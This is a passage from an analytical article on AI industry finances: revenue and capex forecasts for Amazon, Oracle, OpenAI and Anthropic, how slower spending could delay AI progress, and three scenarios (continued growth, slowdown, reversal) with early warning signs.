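| AWS revenue of $1 trillion in five to ten years | Amazon | 18% to 40% a year | Demand that stays ahead of capacity |
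| Oracle cloud revenue of $166 billion in fiscal 2030, from $10 billion in fiscal 2025 | Oracle | 75% a year | Customers that can pay for what they have ordered |
| OpenAI revenue of $200 billion in 2030, from $13 billion in 2025 | OpenAI | 73% a year | Investors who keep covering its losses |

The Goldman Sachs forecast comes from Wang and Chen, and the Oracle and OpenAI forecasts come from Mauboussin and Callahan. Goldman's capex forecast is hard to reconcile with Fitzgerald's. At Goldman's growth rate, the whole industry's AI capex would be about $890 billion in 2027, which is less than Fitzgerald expects from four companies, although his total also includes non-AI spending.

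Oracle's cloud business and OpenAI both expect to grow faster over five years than any American public company of comparable size did between 1950 and 2024, according to data checked by Mauboussin and Callahan. In the 4,385 cases where a company started with sales of $8 billion to $12 billion, the range that includes Oracle's cloud business, sales grew an average of 5.7% a year. Even over ten years, only seven American companies in the past 50 years have grown from $10 billion in sales to $100 billion, according to findings by the research group Epoch AI reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*.

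Recent forecasts have mostly been too low, however. OpenAI's revenue was already running at more than $40 billion a year by August 2026. From there it needs to grow about 50% a year to reach $200 billion in 2030, which is still exceptional but well below the original 73%. Epoch AI had extended the past growth of OpenAI and Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic would catch up in August 2026, when both had revenue of about $43 billion a year. Anthropic reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. (The two are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts the whole price of sales made through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its share.)

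Capex forecasts were also too low, partly because component prices rose. The four companies' forecasts for 2026 totaled about $640 billion in January and $720 billion to $740 billion by October. Amazon raised its own forecast by $20 billion, to $220 billion, but according to Millward, higher prices for memory and other components added the same amount to its costs, so the increase may have bought no extra capacity.

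Even after several forecasts have been too low, the next ones could be too high. Forecasters had also seen several years of rapid telecoms growth by the end of the 1990s, shortly before the industry crashed. Mauboussin found that analysts' three-year sales forecasts for about 1,000 large companies varied far less than actual results had in the past, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8.3 percentage points against 18.7. Actual results are therefore likely to bring larger surprises, in both directions, than the published forecasts suggest.

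The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic may already be slowing. Their combined annual revenue rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. The dates and amounts are uncertain, so You and Bye warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. They offer two interpretations of the surge. AI programming agents became widely useful in late 2025, which could produce a single burst of growth like the one that followed ChatGPT's launch. Alternatively, each improvement in AI could open another large market, in which case growth would continue for as long as the models keep improving.

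### What slower spending would do to AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress assume that developers will keep getting much more computing power. You and Bye describe the cycle behind this growth, in which better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing power, and the added computing power helps produce better AI. A fall in capital spending would weaken this cycle.

How much new computing companies buy each year depends on how much they spend and how much computing a dollar buys. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dollar buys 40% more each year.

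| Growth in spending | Growth in new computing bought | Time until yearly purchases are ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 80% a year, close to the 2026 rate | 1.8 × 1.4 = 2.5 times a year | 2.5 years |
| 16% a year, Goldman's forecast | 1.16 × 1.4 = 1.6 times a year | 4.8 years |
| None | 1.4 times a year | 6.8 years |

If computing were all that mattered, slower spending could therefore delay an advance from early 2029, the date forecast by extending the 2026 rate, to 2031 or 2033. The real delay would probably be shorter, because developers can find more efficient ways to train models or move computing from serving customers to research. The total stock of computing would also keep growing for a while, since companies would still be using most of the servers they had already bought. But researchers need computing to test new methods, so a shortage could also slow improvements in efficiency.

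If models stopped improving tomorrow, You and Bye expect that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a time as more people and businesses adopted what already exists. A slowdown would affect the cloud companies sooner, because customers planning smaller models would order less training capacity.

### Three paths

The three clouds now account for 18% of the five companies' revenue, up from 14% a year earlier. The growth rates in the table illustrate what each path could look like in a typical year.

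| | Continued growth | Slower growth | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue | +50% | +25% | −10% |
| All other revenue | +11% | +9% | +4% |
| **Five companies' revenue** | **+18%** | **+12%** | **+1%** |
| Capex | Rises towards $1 trillion in 2027 | Levels off | Falls sharply |
| Early signs in orders | Backlog grows among customers other than OpenAI and Anthropic | New orders only replace the backlog that companies deliver | Customers delay, shrink or cancel contracts |
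| Early signs in prices and margins | Cloud margins hold up as depreciation rises | Rental prices fall and margins slip | Companies write off servers or shorten their assumed lives |
| Early signs in funding | Cash from operations catches up with capex | Companies cut spending to protect their cash | AI developers fail to raise money, or lenders demand much higher interest |

*Total growth is 18% of the cloud rate plus 82% of the other rate.*

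Growth will most likely continue in 2027, given the orders and the shortage of capacity. It is more likely to slow from 2028. By then revenue growth will be measured from a much larger base, depreciation will be reducing profits, and capex cannot keep rising 80% a year when three of the four companies already spend more on it than they generate in cash. Even if growth slowed to 12%, it would still be slightly faster than in 2024.

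A reversal is less likely than a slowdown but harder to see coming. Revenue is a late sign of one. Cisco's sales still grew 18% in the year its market collapsed. Orders and AI developers' fundraising should weaken first.

Cloud growth could slow because of either limited capacity or limited demand. If data centres are opening late, growth can fall even though demand is as strong as ever, and backlog should keep rising and rental prices should hold. If growth falls while new capacity is opening on schedule and the companies stop renting expensive space from others, demand has become the limit on growth.
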